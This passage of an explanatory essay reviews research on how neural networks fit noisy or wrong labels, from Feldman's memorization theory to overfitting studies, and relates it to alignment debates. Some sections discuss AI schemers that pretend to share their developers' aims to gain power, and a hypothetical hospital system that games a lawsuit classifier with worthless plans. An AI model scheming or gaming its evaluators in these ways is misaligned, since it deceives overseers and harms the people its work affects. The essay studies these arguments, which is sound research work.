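Repetition of the same pictures does not explain the robustness, at least for handwritten digits. Most of the noisy examples were repeats of the clean pictures, so the same digit could appear once with its correct label and many times with random ones. A network cannot fit contradictory labels for an identical picture, whereas it could memorize the one fixed label that Zhang and colleagues gave each picture. Rolnick and colleagues checked whether this mattered with 2,500 clean MNIST digits, taking the noisy examples either from the same digits or from other digits in the dataset. The results were essentially the same.

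### When a wrong label becomes as common as the right one

Real labelling mistakes are rarely uniform. For example, people confuse a 4 with a 9 more often than with a 0. Rolnick and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, in which some wrong labels were more likely than others. A parameter δ set how likely the most common wrong label was. At δ = 0 all wrong labels were equally likely, and at δ = 1 the most common wrong label was as likely as the right one.

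They tried three arrangements, giving most of the extra wrong labels to the digits that a network most often confuses with the right one, to those it confuses least, or to digits in a random order. To find out which digits networks confuse, they trained one repeatedly on a small part of MNIST and recorded its mistakes. In all three arrangements, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ was nearly 1, then fell. At δ = 1, a network that had learned the labels' distribution perfectly would have no basis for choosing between the two leading classes and would be right about half the time.

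These experiments go only as far as the point where a systematic error begins to outnumber the correct labels. If 80% of the marks on long, wrong answers are "good", as in the previous section's invented example, averaging removes the correct marks because they are the minority. The network would then learn the error through the same averaging that protects it from scattered mistakes.

The noise was also simpler than most human error because a wrong label could depend on the true class but not on the particular picture. Every 4 had the same chance of being called a 9, whether or not its loop was closed. Human mistakes tend to concentrate on ambiguous cases, so an error that is rare for 4s in general may be usual for 4s of one shape. Rolnick and colleagues model unreliable labels as a random process "rather than by the output of an adversary", which they consider natural for data gathered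 from the environment. The assumption is less natural when the model being trained determines what the raters see.

### From wrong labels to biased ratings

Zack Davis brought this evidence into the alignment debate with *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between two invented characters. Doomimir expects powerful AI to kill everyone, and Simplicia suspects that alignment may be easier than it once looked. Doomimir argues that because raters will make mistakes, training will favour systems that model the rating process. Simplicia finds this philosophically plausible, but can't reconcile it with networks that learn to recognise digits even when trained on twenty noisy labels for every clean one. She asks why biased ratings shouldn't cause "a small performance reduction" instead of death. She allows that both outcomes may be possible for different kinds of system.

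Her summary of the digit experiment includes the condition that the right label must be slightly more common than the most common wrong one. As with the graders in the previous section, the experiment therefore gives her grounds for reassurance only about kinds of answer that raters misjudge less than half the time.

Simplicia argues more broadly that training data can determine the intended function more precisely than one would expect. Her example is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on some of the sums for a clock with a prime number of hours. It learned to place the numbers on a circle and find the answer by trigonometry, so it also got sums it had not seen right. Doomimir replies that a well-posed mathematical problem has a consistent solution to converge on, but "goodness" does not. He argues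 that a system that learns messier tasks will behave strangely on some inputs that look ordinary to it, and that a powerful optimizer will find those inputs.

Simplicia and Doomimir also argue about a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level during training. An agent trained to collect the coin learned to go right, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. Simplicia points out that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the failure, since the designers of a very powerful system won't get to correct it afterwards. The rewards in this game were all correct, but going right earned the same reward as collecting the coin. The extra episodes separated the two because the game still rewarded collecting the coin. Extra ratings from people who share a bias would not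 separate the truth from the bias in the same way. When Simplicia asks for empirical evidence that the approach won't work for goodness, Doomimir says he has some, but the scene ends before he presents it.

### How many bad networks there are

Another argument for pessimism is that, of the functions that fit the training data, far more do something unwanted on new inputs than behave well. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize a version of this argument from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. Carlsmith considers schemers, AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any ultimate goal and still earn high reward in training, while an honest system needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest systems, which seems to make training more likely to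 produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalize. They take the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 of the assignments are correct on all 992 training problems, and nearly all of these are wrong almost everywhere else. If training picked one of them at random, the network would fail on new problems. But networks trained on the task do generalize, and wider ones, which can represent more functions, usually generalize better.

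Networks can also fit their training data without generalizing. Belrose and Pope report an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks fit the training set almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new examples. Their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training did not produce them. In one illustration, ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy, while nearby bad solutions scored below 53% on a task where guessing would score 50%.

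Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. A die, for example, has countless possible orientations, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner. This is a strong objection to inferring what training will produce from the number of things it could produce. It applies to any argument that takes the random-label result as proof that networks will memorize.

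This view is weaker against point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, which concerns systematic errors in the training data and doesn't rely on a counting argument. The training sums in the addition example were all correct. Belrose and Pope hold that gradient descent shapes nearly all AIs "to mimic some training data distribution". If that distribution contains a regular mistake, an AI that mimics it well will reproduce the mistake.

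One of their own examples, an imagined hospital system, shows the problem. The system asks a language model for *N* plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that even a very large *N* would not make the system blackmail the hospital or hack its own server. It would find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That is reassuring about scheming, but it is also the failure Wentworth described, in which a wide search over imperfect ratings selects a worthless response.

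### Reward as a multiplier

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a different argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. It concerns the step from learning from rewards to wanting them. In the simplest form of policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the change to the weights θ after a response *a* to a situation *s* is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

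where η is the step size, *r* is the reward, and π is the probability the network gave to the response. The gradient is the direction that makes the response more likely, and the reward sets how far the weights move that way. The reward is a multiplier on a change to the network, and the formula does not require the network to represent it or aim at it. Turner concludes that rewards strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and that there is no general reason for the result to be a system that seeks reward. Yudkowsky makes much the same point in item 16 of his list, but draws a much darker conclusion.

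Turner's account implies that a mistaken reward has no effect on training until the model produces a response that earns it. Suppose raters would give top marks to some worthless response that the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing on each attempt. In a training run with a million attempts, the chance that it ever appears is about 0.1%. An ideal search over all possible responses would find it at once, so arguments about perfect reward maximizers can mislead about actual training. But many mistaken rewards are much easier to earn. If raters prefer confident answers, and the model already sounds confident in a third of its responses, training will reinforce those responses from the start. The model doesn't need to know anything about the raters or want their approval.

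### What "simple" can explain

Much of the optimism in this view rests on two claims, that training favors simple functions and that the simple function is usually the right one. In the preliminary paper *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (August 2026), Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue that the second claim is unproven. Classical learning theory has a theorem about simplicity, but it concerns whole classes of models and doesn't cover the networks of Zhang and colleagues, because they can fit arbitrary data.

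According to newer explanations, gradient descent is biased toward the simplest of the models that fit the training data perfectly. Simplicity here is a property of an individual model, such as having small weights, a smooth function or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any of these properties to success on new data in the way that the classical theorem does for classes of models. In their view, the word "simplicity" takes the place of the missing theorem and makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

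Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a model, since a change of encoding can turn a short description into a long one. The number of parameters isn't a reliable measure of simplicity either. The functions sin(α*x*) have only one parameter, α, yet for suitable sets of points of any size, adjusting α can produce any possible labelling.

Belrose and Pope criticize Carlsmith's suggestion that schemers may be simpler than honest systems, because "simplicity" is ambiguous. The same ambiguity also undermines the claim that honest answers are simpler than answers that imitate a biased rater. Christiano encountered this ambiguity in 2015, when selecting for the shortest program favoured modelling the person, while selecting for the smallest circuit favoured looking for the apple.

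Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. One is to assume that the world itself is simple, which they think is too strong to explain much. Another is to assume that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. The most modest is to justify the preference separately for each kind of data. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that photographs have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to find. Teney and colleagues argue that the usual preference for simple functions is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Arpit and colleagues and Rolnick and colleagues worked only with images, the kind of data for which the preference has the best independent support.

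## The view that fitting odd examples is part of learning well

Averaging protected Rolnick and colleagues' networks from random labels, but it works only for kinds of picture that appear many times. If a training set contains a single photograph of a hairless cat, no other photograph can offset an error in its label, and a network must either fit the label or ignore it. On the view this section describes, networks fit such labels because doing so makes them more accurate on new data, and they fit some wrong labels as a by-product. Feldman (2019) formalized this view in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*

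### Kinds that appear only once

In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, contains hundreds of species, photographed close up, among leaves or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution is long-tailed. A learner can't reliably label a subpopulation it has never seen, but one correctly labelled example may be enough for it to label the rest of that subpopulation.

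Suppose a training set contains exactly one example of some kind. The kind may be moderately rare and likely to come up again, or the example may be an outlier unlike anything that will come up later. Its label may also be wrong. A learning algorithm can't distinguish these cases from the training set alone. Fitting an outlier barely affects accuracy, since nothing similar will come up again, but ignoring a kind that does recur lowers accuracy each time it appears.

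A simple example adapted from one of Feldman's shows the size of the loss. A learner has to label photographs of animals as venomous or harmless, and the answer for one kind of animal gives no clue to any other. It trains on 1,000 correctly labelled photographs. In training and afterwards, half of all photographs come from 500 common kinds that each make up one photograph in 1,000, and the other half come from 500,000 rare kinds that each make up one in a million.

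A kind from the first group has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in training, so about 184 of the 500 do. Nearly every photograph from the second group is the only one of its kind, which adds about 500 more, for a total of about 684 one-off photographs. If the learner fits them all, it will label all of those kinds correctly. If it guesses instead, it will be right half the time. The 184 kinds make up 18.4% of new photographs, so guessing on them lowers accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. The 500 very rare kinds make up 0.05% of new photographs, so guessing on them has almost no effect. The learner could ignore the very rare kinds if it could identify them, but it has seen each of the 684 kinds only once and can't tell which group a photograph comes from.

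Each row of the table uses a different mixture of photographs. The remaining photographs in each row come from about ten very common kinds, and the learner sees each kind dozens of times.

| Photographs from one-in-1,000 kinds | Photographs from one-in-a-million kinds | One-off photographs in training | Accuracy lost by guessing on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 37 | 1.8 points |
| 50% | none | 184 | 9.2 points |
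| 50% | 50% | 684 | 9.2 points |
| none | 50% | 500 | 0.03 points |

Feldman's main theorem covers any mixture. Compared with the best possible learner, one that gets some of its one-off training examples wrong has an extra error on new data of at least τ₁ for each of them, where

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\text{average over kinds of } \alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}}{\text{average over kinds of } \alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}}$$

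Here α is the frequency of a kind and *n* is the number of training examples. A kind appears exactly once with probability *n*α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind seen once. In the third row of the table, τ₁ is about 0.27/*n*, so the total loss is about 0.27 times the share of the training set that consists of unfitted one-off examples. If hardly any kinds have frequencies near 1/*n*, as in the last row, τ₁ is tiny and one-off examples are safe to ignore however many there are.

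Feldman also considers a Zipf distribution, in which the *k*th most common kind is 1/*k* as frequent as the most common. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are one-offs and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. In a ten-class problem, the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, and a learner that does no better than guessing on the one-offs has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

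Wrong labels reduce the benefit of fitting without removing it. If 10% of the labels in the venomous-animal case are wrong, a learner that fits its one-off photographs will be right about those kinds 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fitting still adds 7.4 points, although the learner has fitted about 68 wrong labels. The advantage disappears only when the given label is no more likely to be right than some other label. When a mislabelled example belongs to a common kind, its neighbours reveal the right answer, so fitting the wrong label is unnecessary and, as Feldman notes, can do harm.

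### The memorization score

To test the theory, researchers need to measure which labels a network has memorized. Feldman defines the amount by which a training algorithm 𝒜 memorizes example *i* of a dataset *S* as

$$\text{mem}(\mathcal{A}, S, i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training on } S] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training on } S \text{ without example } i]$$

where *h* is the trained network. The probabilities are over the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. For a typical photograph of a dog, a network might give the right label 99% of the time with the photograph in its training set and 98% without it, for a score of 0.01. For a dog labelled "airplane" the two figures might be 99% and 1%, for a score of 0.98. A correctly labelled dog in a lobster costume could score nearly as high, since the score does not depend on whether the label is true.

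Averaged over a dataset, the score is almost exactly the gap between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on new examples. A network that fits its whole training set and gets 76% of new pictures right averages about 0.24. A network that perfectly fits random labels from ten classes, as those of Zhang and colleagues did, averages about 0.9. In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list seven definitions of memorization and complain that many papers use the word as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". They say one definition for language models amounts to plain accuracy, and they credit Feldman's definition with separating memorized examples from those a network gets right through general patterns.

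### What Feldman and Zhang measured

Calculating the score directly would mean retraining the network many times without each example, which for 50,000 examples comes to millions of runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used a method that needs far fewer. They trained each network on a random 70% of the dataset, so every example was in the training set of about 70% of the networks and missing from the others. They could then compare these two groups for every example using the same set of networks. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

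Memorization was common on the two harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored 0.3 or more. Removing those ImageNet pictures and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but if the network had memorized only useless pictures, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones did.

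The theory also implies that memorizing a picture should help a network classify particular new pictures of the same kind. To test this, Feldman and Zhang used the same networks to estimate how much each training picture changed the chance of classifying each test picture correctly. They kept pairs from the same class in which the training picture had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of classifying the test picture correctly by at least 0.15.

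| Dataset | Pairs found | Test pictures in the pairs | Test pictures helped by only one training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

MNIST has many examples of each digit and little variety, so the small number of pairs there is expected under the theory. On CIFAR-100, they then removed the training pictures in the pairs, which are at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test pictures in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. The memorized pictures helped the network classify a few similar pictures and had almost no effect on the rest.

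Some of this benefit is an artefact of data collection. When a training picture raised the chance of classifying a test picture correctly by more than 0.4, the two were almost always near-duplicates or shots from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of these showed similar objects in different photographs.

Feldman and Zhang looked at samples of the pictures with high memorization scores and describe them as a mixture of unusual pictures, outliers and mislabelled ones, but they don't count how many were mislabelled. Removing memorized pictures lowered accuracy overall because the value of the unusual pictures outweighed any harm from the mislabelled ones, so the drop isn't evidence that fitting a wrong label ever helps.

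There is less evidence beyond images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of the theory on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey discussed below, counts it as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to cases where a network has to combine features that it saw only in separate rare examples.

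### Telling rare examples from wrong ones

If a program could pick out the mislabelled examples, engineers could delete them and let the network memorize the rest. The probability that the network gives to the assigned label is not enough on its own to identify them. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the pictures were unusual, another 20% had shuffled labels and the rest were typical. They then ranked the pictures by that probability. The unusual and the mislabelled pictures overlapped more and more as training went on, and by the end the ranking could not separate them.

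D'souza and colleagues then showed the network altered copies, flipped or cropped, of the 20% of pictures with the lowest probabilities in each epoch. The extra views help a network learn an unusual horse, but they don't make "donkey" a predictable label for an ordinary horse. With this targeted augmentation, the unusual and mislabeled pictures stayed apart throughout training. Altering every picture also separated them, until the network began to memorize the wrong labels late in training. The effect on test accuracy was mixed. On CIFAR-10 with rare pictures, accuracy was 60.7% without altered copies, 67.7% with every picture altered, and 83.1% with the targeted method. On CIFAR-100, the targeted method reached only 48.8%, compared with 54.3% for altering every picture.

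In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) distinguish mislabelled examples from rare ones by how quickly a network forgets them. They split the training data into two halves, train a network on the first until it fits every label, and then continue training on the second half alone. For each example in the first half, they record the epoch after which the network never again gives the assigned label. The network usually forgets a dog labelled "airplane" quickly, because the second half contains many correctly labelled dogs that train it to label such pictures "dog". It forgets a one-off picture slowly, because the second half has no similar pictures with a different label.

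On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels flipped at random, ranking pictures by forgetting time gave an AUC of 0.938, meaning that a randomly chosen mislabelled picture had a 93.8% chance of ranking as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Ranking by how late the network learned each picture gave only 0.740. Even with forgetting time, about 1,400 of the 22,500 correct pictures rank as more suspicious than a mislabelled one on average. On CIFAR-100, forgetting time did worse (0.865) than the simpler method of counting the epochs in which the network got the example right (0.899), but a combination of learning and forgetting times beat both (0.926).

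The method also finds real labelling mistakes made by people. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on film reviews labelled positive or negative. The ten reviews they list as forgotten by the third epoch all had the wrong label, among them "Lacks depth", marked as positive. Their results on deleting examples also fit Feldman's account. When they deleted the pictures the network had learned last, accuracy fell further than when they deleted pictures at random, presumably because many of those learned last were rare and useful. When the data were noisy, deleting the pictures the network forgot first raised accuracy.

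These methods work where Feldman would expect them to, so they don't contradict his claim that a learner can't tell a rare example from a wrong one. D'souza and colleagues shuffled labels only among pictures outside their unusual group. In the synthetic data of Maini and colleagues, every mislabelled example comes from a common group, and their proof that the network forgets mislabelled examples first relies on those examples having correctly labelled neighbours. By the same reasoning, a network should forget a rare and mislabelled example as slowly as a rare and correct one. Their method also depends on the step size in the second stage, because with a very small step the network learns the second half of the data without forgetting the first, and with a very large one it forgets everything.

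Looking for label errors among the examples a network forgets first can also single out correctly labeled pictures. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, the pictures it forgot earliest included correctly labeled airplanes on green backgrounds and horses against the sky. The network had been relying on the background, which was misleading in these pictures. Deleting them as probable errors would strengthen that reliance.

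Later methods have similar difficulties. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), a harmless mole labelled as melanoma and a correctly labelled but difficult mole both leave the network uncertain, so uncertainty alone can't distinguish them. The method therefore also checks whether the network's predictions agree with the label during training. The predictions mostly disagree with wrong labels, but switch between agreeing and disagreeing with correct labels on difficult examples. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that detectors tended to mark examples from small classes as untrustworthy. This stopped when the researchers calibrated the model beforehand, adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right.

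Tests with wrong labels on rare examples are still uncommon. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) describes noise in which examples of rare classes are labelled as common ones. It reports that no existing method of simulating noise reproduced this pattern, and introduces its own for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This still doesn't test Feldman's hardest case, since a rare class may contain several similar examples.

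Data on real labelling mistakes suggests that an automatic filter would remove many correctly labelled examples along with the wrong ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found 1,892 pictures in ImageNet's validation set that all 66 supervised classifiers got wrong. People have relabelled the set twice, and 61% of these pictures had a wrong label, against 11.1% of the whole set. Being hard for every network is thus a strong sign of a bad label, but a rule that deleted all 1,892 would also delete about 740 correctly labelled pictures. The relabelling could separate the two groups because people looked at the pictures again, which gave them information that a learner with only the training labels doesn't have.

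### Doubts about the model

Feldman's theorem assumes that the kinds don't overlap and that a learner's answer on one example carries over to the rest of its kind. He calls the first assumption potentially quite restrictive, because it excludes pictures ambiguous between two classes. He proves the second for some linear classifiers in high dimensions, and argues only by analogy that deep networks are likely to behave the same way. The pairs that Feldman and Zhang found are evidence that they do, at least for some kinds of picture. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that the benefit depends on a low rate of wrong labels, and that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

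Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) object in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that memorizing exceptions can prevent a network from learning the right rule. Suppose that nearly all the horses in a training set stand on grass and nearly all the airplanes are in the sky. A network can classify most pictures by their background and memorize the few that don't fit. Its training loss is then close to zero, so further training does little to teach it what a horse looks like, and it misclassifies new horses in unusual places. In Feldman's model, memorizing an exception helps with others of its kind. In this example, the exceptions are the only evidence that the background rule is wrong, and a network that memorizes them one at a time doesn't use that evidence to correct the rule.

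### What a fitted mistake is evidence of

In the venomous-animal case with 10% wrong labels, even a learner built purely for accuracy on new photographs would fit the 68 wrong labels, because it can't separate them from the other 616. Literal loss optimization would produce the same result. A network's fitting wrong labels on unusual examples is therefore weak evidence that training favours the evaluator's answer over the intended one.

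The argument doesn't cover wrong labels on ordinary examples, which the networks of Zhang and colleagues and of Bathula and Joshi also fitted. Feldman and Zhang suggest that people have in effect tuned training procedures for datasets with long tails and few wrong labels, so the procedures fit everything. That would explain why networks keep fitting when researchers add noise, but Feldman and Zhang's experiments don't test this interpretation. The theory also doesn't apply to systematic errors, such as evaluators passing long, wrong answers, which a network can learn without memorizing any single example.

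Preventing memorization lowers test accuracy, even though Arpit and colleagues found that dropout kept a network from fitting random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. Feldman points out that with almost all of their techniques, the networks still fitted the real training labels nearly perfectly but got at most 78% of test pictures right, so they must have memorized many of the training labels. Only two techniques, both of which corrupt the input pixels, held training accuracy to about 97%, and with those, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

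Differential privacy, a method of training that strictly limits how much any one example can affect the result, gives a more direct comparison. In results that Feldman cites, training the same models privately lowered their accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. He expects better techniques to close only part of the gap.

Limiting memorization reduces accuracy most for groups with little data. Feldman calculates the effect of capping every example's memorization score at 0.5 in a ten-class problem with 5,000 kinds of example whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. The cap adds about 1.5 points of error with 50,000 examples and about 3.5 with 10,000. In a dataset that combines two such groups, the smaller one would therefore lose more than twice as much accuracy. He suggests regularizing the smaller group less, which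 requires knowing which examples belong to it.

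## Whether fitted errors spread to new inputs

Feldman's theory doesn't cover the wrong labels that networks fit on ordinary pictures. Fitting such a label might change the network's answer only for that training picture, or also for similar new pictures.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by their error on new inputs as a noisy training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if this error falls to the lowest that any classifier could reach, and catastrophic if it reaches 1 − 1/*K*, the error of guessing among *K* classes. It is tempered if the error levels off between the two.

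### Copying one neighbour or polling fifteen

Suppose pictures fall into two well-separated classes and someone flips 20% of the training labels at random. The simplest method that fits every label gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. That neighbour nearly always belongs to the right class, but its label has a 20% chance of being wrong, so the method mislabels about 20% of new pictures. In this example of tempered overfitting, more data doesn't help because a closer neighbour is just as likely to have a flipped label.

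Now let the 15 nearest training pictures vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least 8 of the 15 labels are wrong, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{j=8}^{15}\binom{15}{j}\,0.2^{\,j}\,0.8^{\,15-j} \approx 0.004$$

The table compares the two methods with a vote of five. The second column assumes that a training picture counts among its own neighbours.

| Method | Flipped training labels fitted (20% flipped) | Error on new pictures (20% flipped) | Error on new pictures (40% flipped) |
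|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| Vote of 5 | 18% | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| Vote of 15 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 21.3% |

The vote does well on new pictures because it overrules nearly all the flipped labels. It is still tempered by Mallinar and colleagues' definition, because its error stays at 0.4% no matter how much training data is added. If the number of voters grows slowly with the training set, the error approaches zero.

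### Fitting every label and still voting

A method can fit every label and still behave like a majority vote almost everywhere. Suppose each training picture's vote is weighted by one divided by the square of its distance from the new picture, and one mislabelled picture sits at the centre of a circle of 14 evenly spaced, correctly labelled ones, each one unit away. At the mislabelled picture, the distance is zero, so its vote outweighs all the others and the method fits the wrong label. A tenth of a unit away, the wrong label wins by 100 to about 14, but half a unit away it loses by 4 to about 19. It wins only within about a quarter of a unit of the mislabelled picture, which is one fifteenth of the circle's area. With more correctly labelled pictures around the circle, that area would be smaller.

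*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) distinguishes the information a model keeps about its training labels from the part that affects its predictions on new inputs. In the test task, the label depends on one feature with eight possible values, and 16 other features are irrelevant. Random noise flips the label 20% of the time for half of the values and 10% for the rest. Five methods trained on 4,096 examples all fitted essentially every label, so they all stored the same amount of noise, about 0.6 bits per example.

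Their error rates on new inputs differed widely. Copying the nearest neighbour gave an error rate 12.5 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, was only 0.5 points above it. A method that Nikolaou built for the purpose was 0.1 points above. It looks up the stored label for any input in the training set and takes a majority vote for all others. Nikolaou supplied it with the relevant feature in advance, so it shows only that a perfect fit is compatible with nearly perfect predictions, but the random forest had no such help. These methods have the same training loss, so fitting every wrong label does not by itself determine how a model will treat new inputs.

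### What trained networks do

Neural networks trained until they fit every label show "tempered" overfitting, according to Mallinar and colleagues. They trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 pictures sorted into animals and vehicles, flipping different shares of the labels. Error on test pictures rose with the share of flipped labels, and larger training sets did not bring it down to zero. Across their classification experiments, the relationship approached a straight line, with each extra percentage point of flipped labels adding about a point of error. With 20% of labels flipped, the network would do about as badly as copying the label of the nearest training example, and would have nearly fifty times the error rate of a majority vote among the 15 nearest. The steady rise in error that Zhang and colleagues saw with partly corrupted labels is consistent with this.

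When Mallinar and colleagues stopped training at the best point, their networks came close to benign. Their datasets were of moderate size, and they have no theory that explains the slope.

This seems to conflict with the robustness that Rolnick and colleagues found, since copying a neighbour's label would usually fail when most labels are wrong. But their networks could not fit every label, because the same pictures appeared with contradictory labels. They could therefore predict the most common label, which a network trained to fit every label apparently does not do.

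Theorists have proved that overfitting can be benign, but mostly under special conditions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all such results for neural networks require inputs with many more dimensions than there are training examples. CIFAR-10 has fewer dimensions than examples, with 3,072 numbers per picture and 50,000 training pictures. For one family of methods, Mallinar and colleagues calculate that the extra error from overfitting is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, so high-dimensional data may make overfitting milder without making it benign. *Deep lifts* (2026) bounds the error when an adversary may alter a fixed share of the labels by a limited amount. The bound levels off above zero, at a value that grows with that share.

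A later experiment is more favourable to large networks. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs and added 1,400 pictures of automobiles with random "cat" or "dog" labels. Small or shallow networks got worse at cats and dogs as they fitted the automobiles. Large, deep ones reached their best test accuracy only after fitting all the random labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report the same behaviour when the random labels were on cats and dogs, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the automobiles looking nothing like the test pictures. The noise may still have lowered accuracy, since a network can be at its best after fitting the noise and still be worse than one trained on clean labels. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the large gap that Mallinar and colleagues found between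 stopped and fully trained networks, and the differences in data and training may not account for the disagreement.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also solved a simplified case exactly, using a model from *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026). A share ε of the training labels is random and the rest follow a simple rule. The learner is a kernel method, which predicts from a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training examples. When inputs have many dimensions, the table of similarities between training examples is approximately

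$$K \approx \mu_1^2\, C + \mu_\star^2\, I$$

*C* measures the ordinary overlap between two inputs. *I* is 1 when an example is compared with itself and 0 otherwise, so it lets the method correct its output on one training example without directly changing its output on a new input. The unlimited weight at zero distance has the same effect in the weighted vote.

The outcome depends on the ratio of the two parts, *b* = μ⋆²/μ₁². If *b* is too small, fitting the last random labels makes predictions worse. If it is too large, predictions improve throughout training but end up worse than they could be. The best value is

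$$b = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

or about 1.45 when 20% of the labels are random. With that ratio, the model that fits every label has a lower error than any other model in the family, stopped at any time. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not show that real networks learn anything like this ratio.

### A rule and its exceptions in one network

Even a network trained on purely random labels learns something general about its inputs. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then continued training it on 25,000 different pictures. In one setting it learned the new pictures faster than a network starting from scratch, whether their labels were real or random. Larger weights alone can speed up training, so the researchers rescaled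 the weights to their original size before training on the new pictures.

They traced much of the benefit to the network's first layer. They proved that, for idealized inputs, this layer's weights align with the principal components of the data, the directions in which the inputs vary independently of one another. Random labels favour no direction, so only the structure of the inputs can shape the average result. In a small network, replacing the first-layer weights with random ones that had the same statistics as the trained ones recovered nearly all of the gain.

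With a different scale of initial weights and number of random classes, the earlier training slowed later learning instead. Many units in the later layers had specialized to the old images and no longer responded to the new ones. Widening the layers reduced the problem. In both settings, the network ended with lower test accuracy on real labels than one trained from scratch, so a useful first layer did not fully offset the harm from the random labels.

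Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) found a similar division between early and late layers when only some labels were wrong, in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They shuffled a fraction of the CIFAR-100 labels, half of them in the runs they show in most detail, and trained several networks until the networks fitted almost all the labels. At each layer they measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the groups of pictures, with the mislabelled pictures grouped once by their assigned labels and once by their true ones.

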